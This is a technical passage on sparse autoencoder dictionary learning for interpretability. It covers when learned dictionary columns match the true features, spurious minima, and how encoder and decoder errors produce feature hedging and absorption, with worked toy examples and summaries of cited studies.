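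The effect of a missing column depends on how much the missing feature overlaps with the existing columns. Suppose a third feature has no column and lies 60 degrees from d_1, which is correctly learned. When this third feature appears alone at strength 1, the first latent fires at 0.5 and the residual has length 0.866. If the angle is 120 degrees, the missing feature lowers the first latent's activation whenever it appears together with the first feature. If the missing feature is perpendicular to every column, it doesn't affect the codes and remains entirely in the residual.

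An existing column may also tilt to cover part of a missing feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives when this must happen, assuming that every input gets the optimal code under an L1 penalty. A feature can stay in the residual without tilting any column if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the optimal "dog" column includes some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is a form of feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature to lower reconstruction error. If "labrador" appeared in 30% of "dog" inputs, with both features at strength 1, the best single column without biases or a penalty would tilt 20 degrees from "dog" toward "labrador".

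### When the data determine the dictionary

Such errors would be less of a concern if only one dictionary could reproduce the activations. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that this is so under three conditions:

- Overlap is low enough that no two different codes with at most k active entries produce the same activation. This is the spark condition.
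- The true codes have at most k active entries, and so do the codes of any competing dictionary.
- The combinations are varied. It is enough for every possible set of k features to occur k + 1 times, with random strengths.

Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all these activations must then equal D up to order and scale. For example, when k = 1, each activation is a multiple of one true direction, so the learned column that reproduces it must be parallel to that direction. Two features cannot share a column, because their directions would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out.

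Hillar and Sommer make no assumption about the encoder, so their result applies to any algorithm that reproduces the data with codes this sparse. The result requires far more varied data than any real dataset contains, since 4,096 features with k = 40 give more than 10^96 possible sets of 40 active features. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect that fewer samples would be enough.

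When features overlap too much, a wrong dictionary can reproduce every activation perfectly. The three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees with at most two active, are an example. The spark condition requires at least 2k dimensions, which is four here, but the plane has only two. Rotating the dictionary by 60 degrees puts its columns at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. These columns also divide the plane into three sectors, so they reproduce every activation with at most two active latents, but each is 60 degrees from the nearest true direction.

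Each column of the rotated dictionary is a merged feature, the sum of two true directions. A pair of features at strength 1 activates one rotated latent at strength 1, while a single feature activates two latents. If pairs at strength 1 are more common than single features, the wrong dictionary has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty than the true one. Better inference cannot fix this, because the wrong columns give a lower training loss.

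Nelson and colleagues replace the requirement for every combination with conditions on the combinations the SAE uses. Dictionary columns must have low overlap within the union of any two observed sets of active latents. No two latents may always fire together, and the activation strengths within each observed set must vary. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct accurately, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem assumes an encoder expressive enough to reach that low error, which a one-layer encoder may not be able to do. It also doesn't establish that either SAE recovers the true dictionary and codes.

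Their experiments on synthetic data agree with the theorem. SAEs that allowed negative activations and used a five-step encoder had a mean squared error of 0.001 on random dictionaries, and the average cosine similarity between matched columns of two training runs was 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design had an error of 0.148 and a cosine similarity of 0.797, slightly below the standard TopK SAE's 0.813. The theorem guarantees near agreement only when reconstruction error is low, so it offers little assurance for the Pythia-160M results.

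Hierarchies weaken the guarantee for directions even when the right latents fire. Suppose that a child feature with direction d_j occurs only when its parent, with direction d_i, is present. Peng and colleagues point out that for any number λ ≥ 0,

z_i d_i + z_j d_j = (z_i + λz_j) d_i + z_j (d_j − λd_i)

The two sides use the same number of latents, which fire on the same inputs, but the child's column has changed from d_j to d_j − λd_i. If the two directions are perpendicular, λ = 0.364 tilts the column 20 degrees away from the parent. A latent can therefore detect a child feature perfectly while its column points in the wrong direction.

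### What the best dictionary looks like at each size

In practice nobody knows the true number of features, so the learned dictionary is usually too small or too large. Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect correct columns even when it is too small. Suppose someone must describe the view from a window in few words and coins "sidewalktree" for a tree beside a sidewalk. This saves a word until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes a second word, "nosidewalk", which cancels the saving. They also prove that if the true codes use K features and combine them richly enough, any smaller dictionary with low enough overlap that reproduces the data exactly must sometimes use at least 2K latents.

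Their main theorem covers approximate reconstruction. A dictionary of m columns recovers a feature if that feature's frequency exceeds some constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. So common features get accurate columns, and rare ones may be missing. The theorem assumes that:

- each feature in any pair sometimes occurs without the other;
- the number of active latents allowed per input matches the truth;
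- the dictionary and its codes together come within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss.

It includes no learned encoder, so an SAE satisfies the last condition only if its encoder is good enough.

The guarantee is numerically weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 4,096 columns is guaranteed to recover only on the order of √4,096 = 64 features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations. They also trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on activations from two embedding models. About 70% of the columns in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. But they counted a cosine of 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so a column with a 20-degree tilt would still pass.

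The number of latents an SAE is required to activate per input (its L0) also affects what it learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with an average of 11 active features per input. SAEs trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in correlated features, while with an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 made columns tilt towards positively correlated features and away from negatively correlated ones. These SAEs had ordinary learned encoders, so the experiments do not separate the effect of sparsity on the dictionary from its effect on the encoder.

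Dorrell removes the encoder and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. If two features are never both off and their directions overlap positively, the optimum may not keep them separate, since merging them adds little to the loss. Strong correlation alone does not cause this merging if the features are sometimes both off. The analysis also implies that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one does. An SAE can satisfy this condition through feature absorption, where the general latent does not fire whenever the specific one does.

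A feature present in more than half of inputs gets two columns pointing in opposite directions, at least when the penalty is small. The offset b moves to the feature's median strength, so one latent fires when the feature is stronger than the median and the other when it is weaker. An input without the feature can then produce a positive activation.

Past some width, adding columns to an L1-penalized dictionary stops bringing it closer to the true one. When two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, giving each its own latent incurs an L1 penalty of 2, while a single column for the pair reproduces the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. Dorrell shows that, with enough columns available, an optimal dictionary has one for every direction in which data points lie from b. Peng and colleagues' more optimistic results apply to dictionaries no larger than the true one, with a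 cap on the number of active latents. The two analyses are compatible, but they imply opposite choices of width when the number of features is unknown.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the encoder in its analysis. Its closed-form solution shows that even an optimal SAE can shrink features or lose them. The proof of full recovery requires extreme sparsity and, according to Dorrell's summary, feature directions with no positive overlap.

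### Spurious minima in the training loss

Even when the true dictionary minimizes the loss, training may not find it. The loss is not jointly convex in the dictionary and the codes, so gradient descent can stop at a solution with a higher loss.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) prove in *Sparse and spurious* that the sparse coding loss very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with more features than dimensions, noise and some outliers. They assume codes are fitted to each sample rather than produced by an encoder. The guarantee helps only if training starts close enough to that minimum. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), an earlier analysis of the same problem, described extending the local guarantee to a global one as an open difficulty.

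Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct the bad solutions explicitly. Let two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let only one be active at a time. The SAE has two latents, of which at most one may fire. Consider this state:

- The first latent has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (0.5, 0.5).
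- The second latent's row and column are both zero, so it never fires.

Either feature activates the first latent at 1 and gives the reconstruction (0.5, 0.5). Each squared error is 0.5, for a total loss of 1, whereas a correct SAE would have zero loss. But the gradient is zero. The first latent's encoder row and decoder column are each already optimal given the other. The second latent's decoder column gets no gradient because the latent never fires, and its encoder row gets none because the column is zero. A perfect solver would not help either, since the best code for each feature under this dictionary is still an activation of 1.

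Suppose the features are divided into groups, one group per latent, so that some encoder can produce the grouping and at least one group has several features. Every such grouping provably has a solution with positive loss that cannot be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. This is called a partial minimum, a weaker condition than a local minimum because changing both halves at once might still lower the loss. The result establishes that there are many solutions where training might get stuck, but not how often it does. It assumes a one-layer encoder without biases and features so sparse that inputs with two active features barely affect the loss.

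Under the same assumptions, zero loss does not guarantee correct columns either, because the loss requires only that each feature be reconstructed when it appears alone. The rotated dictionary in the plane meets this requirement if its encoder rows point along its columns and are twice as long. Each true feature then activates the two nearest latents at strength 1, and the sum of their columns reproduces the feature exactly. An L1 penalty or a limit of one active latent would rule out this solution when features occur alone.

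Some evidence suggests that real training gets stuck. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. Reinitializing latents that never fired, after the first 5,000 steps, led to a lower final loss than leaving them alone. The ordinary run therefore had not reached the lowest achievable loss, but this result does not show which of its columns were wrong.

### Why rare features learn slowly

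A decoder column changes only on inputs where its latent fires. For one isolated feature, present with probability ρ at strength 1, suppose that the codes are correct and fixed. If e is the difference between the learned column and the true direction, the average gradient is proportional to ρe, so after training time t the error is

e(t) = e(0) · exp(−ηρt)

where η is the learning rate. Reducing a tilt from 20 degrees to 1 takes a time of about 3/(ηρ). A feature present on one input in 10,000 needs 1,000 times as long as a feature present on one in 10.

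Vafaii and colleagues prove a general version for features that occur together. With ordinary gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary error takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long to shrink as the fastest, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest activation frequencies. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i, this factor is 16,384 for a dictionary of 16,384 columns. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size to each parameter. Under a simplified version of Adam with known codes and fixed step sizes, the lower bound falls to the square root of ρ_max/ρ_min, or 128 in this example. Dividing each update by the feature's frequency would remove the difference in speed, and Vafaii and colleagues' training method approximates this.

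The theorem holds the codes fixed, so the slowdown does not come from bad inference. The slowdown worsens with width because additional columns are useful mainly for even rarer features. A rare feature's column may therefore still be tilted at the end of training, even if the data uniquely determine the correct direction and no spurious minimum traps training.

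## How joint training passes errors between encoder and decoder

Researchers can study one half of an SAE at a time when they know the codes or the dictionary, but neither is known during training. The decoder learns its columns from the encoder's codes, and the encoder learns to produce codes that suit those columns. An error in either half therefore changes what the other half learns.

### The best decoder for a given encoder

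Suppose the encoder is fixed, whether or not its codes are correct. Leave out the biases and let the columns have any length. The best decoder minimizes the average of ‖x − D'z'‖², and at the minimum the derivative with respect to D' is zero:

E[(x − D'z')z'ᵀ] = 0

where E is the average over inputs. Substituting x = Dz and solving for D' gives

D' = D E[zz'ᵀ] E[z'z'ᵀ]⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression, with the latents' activations as predictors and the activation vector as the outcome. The inverse exists unless one latent's activation is always a fixed linear combination of the other latents' activations.

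If the codes are correct (z' = z), the product M of the two averages is the identity, and D' = D. In general, column j of D' is the sum of the true directions d_i, each weighted by M_ij, which measures how much the strength of feature i changes with latent j when the other latents stay constant. Wrong codes therefore generally produce columns that are mixtures of true features. An exception is an encoder that returns every strength at 80% of its true value, which makes M 1.25 times the identity, so the columns are too long but point in the right directions.

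The pair of features at 60 degrees shows how far the mixing can go. Fix the encoder rows at the true directions, d_1 and d_2. Because of the overlap, the code for strengths (z_1, z_2) is (z_1 + 0.5z_2, 0.5z_1 + z_2), and the formula gives the columns

d'_1 = (1, −0.577), d'_2 = (0, 1.155)

Each decoder direction is 30 degrees from the true direction. The decoder holds the vectors that an exact encoder would need as its rows, and the encoder holds the true feature directions. The reconstruction is still perfect on every input.

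An encoder error in one latent can also tilt another latent's decoder column. Suppose two features are perpendicular and the second latent is always right, but the first also responds to the second feature, so that z'_1 = z_1 + 0.364z_2. The best columns are then d'_1 = d_1 and d'_2 = d_2 − 0.364d_1. Because the first latent's column is correct and the second's is tilted by 20 degrees, someone who inspected only the decoder would wrongly conclude that the second latent was misfiring.

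Reconstruction is perfect here too, so only the sparsity term favors the true solution. When the second feature appears alone, two latents fire instead of one. With the columns rescaled to length 1, the L1 penalty on that input is 1.43λ instead of λ.

### How the encoder adapts to a mixed column

A column can become a mixture even if the encoder makes no mistake. Take an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, both at strength 1 when present. The first feature appears in 25% of inputs. The second appears only together with the first, in 20% of those inputs. Fix the encoder so that it reports the first feature correctly. Then

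E[xz'] = 0.25d_1 + 0.05d_2 and E[z'²] = 0.25

so the best column is d_1 + 0.20d_2, which is 11.3 degrees from d_1. An offset b would not prevent this, because the activation is already zero whenever the latent is silent.

Now let the encoder adapt. With only one latent, the activation that best reconstructs x is x·d'/‖d'‖², so the best encoder row points along the column. Forcing the two to match (a tied encoder) therefore costs nothing here. The new row overlaps with the second feature, and the latent fires 1.2 times as strongly when both features are present as when the first is alone. Inputs with both features now count for more in the regression, which raises the second feature's weight in the column from 0.20 to

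(0.2 × 1.2) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2) = 0.231

The encoder adapts again, and the weight rises to 0.235. It settles at √5 − 2 = 0.236, where the column is 13.3 degrees from d_1.

| State of the SAE | Weight of second feature in column | Activation with both features, relative to first alone | Average squared error when first feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct encoder, column d_1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
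| Correct encoder, best column | 0.200 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Both halves adapted | 0.236 | 1.236 | 0.153 |

Most of the decoder column's tilt appears before the encoder changes. The encoder's adaptation adds only two degrees, but it makes the latent's activation 24% higher for the same amount of the first feature when the second is present. It also makes the error harder to undo. Restoring the correct encoder while keeping the final decoder column would raise the average squared error from 0.153 to 0.161. Restoring d_1 as the column while keeping the final encoder row would raise it to 0.208, even with the best choice of scale. Reducing the squared error would require changing both the encoder row and the decoder column, and adding a latent for the second feature.

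This is the mechanism of feature hedging in its simplest form. It depends on the missing latent, since with two latents and correct codes the formula returns both true directions. But a latent that often fails to fire has a similar effect. Suppose that, in the same data, the second feature has its own latent, which misses half of the feature's occurrences at random. The first column then becomes d_1 + 0.111d_2, a tilt of 6.3 degrees. The weight is 0.111 because the second feature is present in 11.1% of the inputs where the first latent fires and the second does not. If the second latent misses every occurrence, the weight is 0.20, the same as with no second latent.

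### Errors that cancel in the reconstruction

The encoder adapts to dictionary errors in the same way, as the column tilted by 20 degrees shows. When both perpendicular features are present at strength 1, the best code under the tilted dictionary is (1.064, 0.636) instead of (1, 1). With this code, the encoder's and dictionary's contributions to the residual cancel exactly.

On this input, the encoder and decoder errors cancel, leaving a residual of zero. Training therefore corrects neither, because the gradients of the reconstruction loss for both are proportional to the residual. If the encoder gave the correct code, (1, 1), the residual would be (0.060, −0.342), and the gradient would lower the second latent's activation, moving the encoder away from the correct code. The same residual would also turn the decoder's first column back towards d_1, but only until the encoder adapted and the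 residual disappeared.

Only inputs where the first feature appears alone still correct the tilt, because they leave a nonzero residual that turns the column back. If all strengths are equal and the first feature appears alone in a tenth of its inputs, the column gets this correction a tenth as often as it would if the feature always appeared alone. If the feature never appears alone, the tilt can persist indefinitely.

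An L1 penalty reinforces the error on inputs that contain both features. The wrong encoder and decoder together reconstruct the activation as well as the true dictionary does with the correct code, but the wrong code sums to 1.70 instead of 2, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

A low training loss therefore does not show that either the encoder or the decoder is accurate. Mencattini and colleagues point to a related trade-off in SAEs with a fixed limit on active latents, where the dictionary that reconstructs best may be one whose columns each mix several concepts.

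### How wrong codes bias the dictionary's gradient

Gradient descent doesn't solve for the best decoder at every step, but wrong codes bias its updates in the same way. For one input, the gradient of ½‖x − D'z'‖² with respect to D' is −(x − D'z')z'ᵀ. Splitting the residual into its two parts gives

gradient = (D' − D)z'z'ᵀ − D(z − z')z'ᵀ

When the codes are correct, the second term is zero and the first moves the dictionary towards D. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (Tolooshams and Ba, 2021) takes this as the ideal gradient direction and measures how far other gradients depart from it.

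When the codes are wrong, the second term remains even if D' = D, so training that starts from the true dictionary will move away from it unless the errors z − z' are uncorrelated with the code z'. Large errors that are uncorrelated with the code can therefore do less harm than small errors that always occur in the same combinations of features.

When the decoder columns have fixed length, shrinkage in the encoder's codes can tilt the columns away from the true feature directions. Suppose that two perpendicular features appear equally often alone and together, and that the encoder returns 0.8 for every feature present at strength 1. If the columns could grow, they would become 1.25 times as long and keep their directions. Because their length is fixed at 1, part of each feature stays in the residual. When both features are present, the residual contains some of each, so each column can reduce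 the error by turning towards the other feature. With the codes held at 0.8 and no biases, the loss is lowest when both columns have tilted by about 6 degrees.

With an offset b, the columns turn towards each other only if the features occur together more often than chance. In either case, an error in strength becomes an error in direction because the columns have a fixed length. This would help explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues gained so little by rescaling the latents of a trained SAE, since rescaling changes the strengths but does not correct the tilted columns.

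Tolooshams and Ba prove results about this bias for an encoder that runs ISTA, which is FISTA without momentum, using the decoder's dictionary. One result is that, up to constant factors, the error in the final code is at most the error in the dictionary plus the error that the L1 penalty would cause even with the true dictionary.

Two further theorems cover the step back from code to dictionary. In both, the dictionary's update treats the codes as given, as the decoder's update does in an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights. If λ decreases over the encoder's iterations according to a suitable schedule, each update reduces the squared error of every column by at least a fixed fraction ψ, so the columns converge to the true directions. If λ stays fixed, the guarantee is only

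new squared error ≤ (1 − ψ) × old squared error + ε

where ε is proportional to λ². Repeating this update guarantees a squared error of about ε/ψ and no better, so the distance that remains between a column and its true direction is bounded by a multiple of λ. Making λ tiny is not a way out, because the theorem also needs it to be large enough to keep the latents of absent features silent.

Their experiments fit these theorems. On synthetic data with 1,500 features in 1,000 dimensions, 20 of them active at a time, training with a fixed λ did not reach the true dictionary. Training with a decreasing λ reached it, and so did training with a hard threshold, which sets small activations to zero without shrinking large ones.

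The proofs assume that the dictionary starts close to the true one, that its columns are nearly perpendicular, and that strengths are symmetric around zero. An SAE, however, starts from random weights and has non-negative activations. The theorems therefore show that bias from the L1 penalty can limit the dictionary's accuracy for one kind of encoder late in training, but they do not quantify the tilt in a trained SAE.

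### When approximate codes are good enough

A good dictionary can be learned from inexact codes. In *Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery*, Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski (2021) prove that when an iterative solver stops early, the error in the dictionary's gradient is at most a constant times the error in the code. Both errors are relative to what a fully converged solver would give under the current dictionary, so the bound does not cover the bias from the L1 penalty.

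In their synthetic experiments, with 50 features in 30 dimensions, about 40 iterations were enough to recover the dictionary reasonably well, even though the loss was still far from its optimum. They conclude that solving for optimal codes at every training step is unnecessary. In an image-denoising test, training with 20 iterations per step took 80 seconds and performed close to the best they obtained. Standard dictionary learning took 600 seconds.

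This result weighs against the theory, but it may not carry over to SAEs. A solver that stops early still uses the current dictionary, so its codes improve whenever the dictionary does. An SAE's encoder has to learn each dictionary change separately, and its single linear step limits how good it can get. The synthetic feature strengths also came from a distribution centred on zero, so the product z_i z_j for two features that occur together averages to zero. This removes the pull that shrinkage exerts between non-negative features.

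If the encoder and dictionary share weights, the gradient can also reach the dictionary through the encoder. This path lets training account for how changing a dictionary column changes the codes. Malézieux and colleagues found that using this path improved the gradient's direction by up to 20% on image patches when the encoder ran for at most 50 iterations. Over longer runs, errors could build up while the wrong latents were active. In one synthetic test, the derivative of the code with respect to the dictionary became unstable for 40% of the inputs.

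On this second path, Tolooshams and Ba find that computing the gradient from the reconstruction loss alone, while keeping the L1 penalty inside the encoder, removes one source of bias from their bound. It also brought the learned dictionary closer to the true one in their experiments. The penalty still shrinks the codes, so some bias remains.

Another approach is to correct the dictionary update for uncertainty in the codes. In Vafaii and colleagues' training method, each code is a list r of probabilities that the features are present, and the dictionary stops changing when

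D' = E[xrᵀ] (E[rrᵀ + diag(r(1 − r))])⁻¹

Apart from the added diagonal term, this is the best-decoder formula with r as the code. A latent with probability 0.5 adds 0.25 to its diagonal entry, while a latent with probability 0 or 1 adds nothing. If the probabilities are correct and the features are independent given the activation, the formula returns the true dictionary, even though r may never equal the true code of zeros and ones. In practice the features are only approximately independent given the activation, as in the rain and sprinkler example.

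### Learning both halves at once

O'Neill and colleagues tested the coupling directly in their third synthetic experiment, where both the codes and the dictionary were unknown. They generated the data as before and did five runs of 100,000 steps, training on 1,024 inputs and testing on another 1,024.

They compared a standard SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder, and sparse coding, which optimizes the code for each input while it learns the dictionary. A fourth method took the standard SAE's learned dictionary and optimized only the codes. The results were:

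| Method | Recovery of codes | Recovery of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Baseline | Baseline |
| SAE dictionary with optimized codes | Similar to baseline | Same dictionary |
| MLP encoder | Slightly better | About 10% better |
| Sparse coding | More than 10% better than the others | About 10% better |

The MLP result is the clearest evidence that encoder errors affect the dictionary. The standard SAE and the MLP version had the same kind of decoder and the same training objective, so the difference in their dictionaries must come from the encoder. Both encoders also end in a nonlinearity, so neither had an advantage in handling the negative strengths in the data, which sparse coding could represent directly.

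When O'Neill and colleagues optimized the codes for each sample using the true dictionary, they got better codes than with any other method. When they used the dictionary the SAE had learned, the optimized codes ended up no better than those from the SAE's own encoder. By that stage, the codes could not improve much without better dictionary columns.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The training set was tiny, and the data contained no correlated features, which are the main source of mixing in the one-latent example. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, the MLP and the standard encoder recovered the codes about equally well, though the MLP did slightly better with more dimensions. Sparse coding did better than both in nearly every setting. The MLP's dictionary columns improved by about 10%, but its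 codes improved only slightly.

### Do poor codes make training runs disagree?

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often learn different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that these differences arise partly because each run updates its dictionary using codes that are worse than the best available. This hypothesis goes beyond the results on biased gradients, which concern a dictionary's distance from the true dictionary, because it concerns the distance between two learned dictionaries.

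A bias alone does not make training runs disagree. In the one-latent example, the decoder column settles 13.3 degrees from d_1 whatever its starting point, as long as the latent fires there. Two runs would therefore have a decoder cosine similarity of 1 and the same error. Poor codes cause disagreement only if the code errors differ between runs. This could happen if random starting weights lead the encoders to mix up different features, and each decoder then adapts to its own encoder's errors. This is plausible, but no theorem covered here establishes it for SAEs.

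Choi and colleagues' experiments give the hypothesis mixed support. They replaced the encoder with FISTA during training and tested two additions. The first, refitting, keeps the latents that FISTA selects and re-estimates their strengths without the L1 penalty. The second penalizes latents that fire together and have very similar columns. The dictionaries had 12,288 columns, and about 110 to 130 latents were active per input. The table gives the decoder cosine similarity between runs, separately for activations from Pythia-160M and from CLIP, an image model. The share of columns that were neither near-duplicates nor permanently inactive is in brackets.

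| Training method | Pythia-160M | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA codes only | 0.29 (3%) | 0.84 (25%) |
| With refitting | 0.84 (74%) | 0.85 (55%) |
| With similarity penalty | 0.30 (28%) | 0.70 (100%) |
| With both | 0.81 (100%) | 0.78 (100%) |

On Pythia-160M, solving for each code separately gave a similarity between runs of 0.29, far below the average of about 0.71 for ordinary SAEs across all the models and dictionary sizes in the study. Refitting raised it to 0.84, as expected if shrunken strengths had been distorting the dictionary. But refitting also allowed a smaller λ, 1.5 instead of 3.0, for a similar number of active latents, and 9,767 latents that had never fired began to fire. The improvement may come as much from those latents as from better gradients.

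On CLIP, refitting made almost no difference to the agreement between runs. The similarity penalty removed nearly all the duplicate columns but lowered the agreement, so part of the high agreement without the penalty came from those duplicates. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of code quality.

Nelson and colleagues give two reasons why an SAE's solution may not be unique. One is that the encoder may be too simple to find the right codes. They cite earlier work in which an encoder needed a special recurrent design to imitate an exact solver well, even when trained on the solver's outputs. The other is that the dictionary's columns may overlap too much, in which case even a better encoder cannot determine which code is right. Little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that avoid this problem. Their own five-step encoder did not improve agreement between runs on Pythia-160M,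 which is also evidence against the encoder being the only cause. Training can also stop at different partial minima, where two runs have different dictionaries and each encoder is already the best one for its own decoder.

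## Recognizing merged and absorbed features in the weights

When an encoder and decoder adapt to each other's errors, the resulting pattern in the weights depends on the cause. These patterns are clearest in toy models with perpendicular features. If the true feature directions are known, the dot product of a latent's encoder row or decoder column with each direction gives that feature's component in the row or column. In a correct latent, the row and column both have a nonzero component for the same one feature and zero for every other.

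Feature hedging adds a second feature to a latent's encoder row and decoder column, with the same sign in both. In feature absorption, the general latent's encoder row has a negative component of the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder column has a positive component of the general feature. An SAE with too few active latents also mixes correlated features, even when each has its own latent.

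### Hedging in SAEs with one latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features, each at strength 1 when present. The first feature appeared in 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how often the second appeared with and without it:

| Relation | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | Its frequency when the first is absent | Its component in the trained latent |
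|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative |

In the hierarchical case, the second feature's component was about a quarter of the first's in both the row and the column. This agrees with the earlier one-latent calculation with the same frequencies, where this ratio settled at 0.236 in both the encoder and the decoder.

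The offset b explains the signs. Suppose the latent fires exactly when the first feature is present. Let p be the second feature's frequency when the first is present, and q its frequency when the first is absent. When the latent is silent, only the offset can reconstruct the second feature, and its best contribution is the average amount, q·d_2. When the latent fires, the average amount is p·d_2, so the decoder column adds the difference, (p − q)·d_2. The column's weight on the second feature is therefore 0.2 in the hierarchical case, 0.1 for positive correlation and −0.1 for negative correlation. The encoder then adapts to the column, so the encoder row gets the same sign.

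For independent features, p equals q and the column contains none of the second feature's direction. The second feature's average contribution goes entirely into the offset, and the trained SAE's offset did contain that direction, at a magnitude of 0.2. Chanin and colleagues compare the offset to a feature that is always present, so every other feature is beneath it in a hierarchy.

Of the three cases, a stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only in the one where the features are positively correlated but either can appear alone. In that case, a row that includes the second feature also makes the latent fire on inputs without the first, and the penalty increases the loss for those extra activations. The latent was mixed at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and clean at 0.1. In the hierarchical case, the second feature never appears alone, so including it in the row doesn't make the latent fire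 more often. A negative component doesn't either, so the penalty does not discourage it.

Reconstruction loss alone can cause hedging. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss at directions between d_1 and d_2 for a latent whose row and column are the same unit vector. When the first feature appeared alone in 30% of inputs and with the second in 10%, the loss was lowest at a mixture of the two directions. Adding an L1 penalty of 0.1 made no visible difference. Without the penalty, the best direction is 17 degrees from d_1. Swapping the two frequencies moves it to 40 degrees, where the latent represents both features almost equally.

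Hedging between correlated features disappears when each has its own latent. SAEs with two latents recovered both directions exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with the weaker penalty. An SAE trained on a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely. Chanin and colleagues added latents to trained SAEs, measured how the existing columns moved, and found signs of hedging at every width they tried, up to 65,536 latents.

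### Absorption in SAEs with two latents

A second latent does not solve the problem for a hierarchy. Suppose that the second feature, the child, occurs only when the first, the parent, is also present. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child the word "short". A correct SAE fires two latents on "short". The following SAE fires only one:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
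| Parent latent | d_1 − d_2 | d_1 |
| Child latent | d_2 | d_1 + d_2 |

When the parent appears alone, x = d_1. The parent latent fires at 1, the child latent does not fire, and the reconstruction is d_1. When both features are present, x = d_1 + d_2. The parent latent's activation is 1 − 1 = 0, while the child latent fires at 1 and reconstructs both features. If the child appeared alone, the SAE would wrongly add the parent to the reconstruction, but such inputs do not occur.

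Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the L1 penalty favours this solution. They consider a range of SAEs between the correct one and the absorbing one:

- The parent latent has row d_1 − δd_2 and column d_1.
- The child latent has row d_2 and column d_2 + δd_1.

The SAE is correct at δ = 0 and fully absorbing at δ = 1. It reconstructs every input perfectly for any δ in between. When both features are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, so their sum falls from 2 to 1 as δ increases. Gradient descent can therefore move from the correct SAE to the absorbing one, reducing the penalty throughout without increasing the reconstruction loss.

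The proof allows columns of any length. If the child's column must have length 1, its latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. The sum still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, but by less than it does without this constraint. The number of active latents does not fall until δ reaches 1.

The researchers then trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature appeared in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbing rows and columns for that pair, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. A follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, reports that on an input with both features, the parent latent's activation was 0 and the child latent's was 1.42. The length of d_1 +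 d_2 is 1.41, so the child latent was reconstructing both features at full strength. The post also reports the same pattern under superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions.

Hedging gives the parent latent's encoder row a positive component along the child feature, while absorption makes that component negative. With one latent, the child's component is about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder row and the decoder column. With a second latent and full absorption, the child's component in the parent latent's encoder row is negative and as large as the parent's, and the decoder column has no child component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use these opposite signs to balance the two errors in Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller groups of their latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

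### Partial absorption

In the experiments so far, the parent always had the same strength. An absorbing latent adds the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot reconstruct both exactly if their relative strength varies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues varied the parent's strength slightly around 1 and found the following activations when the child was present at strength 1:

| Parent's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
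|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit the equations with δ = 0.78. The vector d_2 + 0.78d_1 has length 1.27, which matches the child latent's activation. The parent latent supplies the remaining parent feature, which is 0.22 at strength 1 and 0.12 at strength 0.9. At strength 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much of the parent feature. The parent latent cannot take a negative value to correct the excess, so its activation is zero. A larger δ would lower the penalty further but cause such overshoots more often.

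This is partial absorption. It is easy to miss if you check only whether the parent latent fires, because the latent is still active on most inputs with the child, but at less than a quarter of the correct value.

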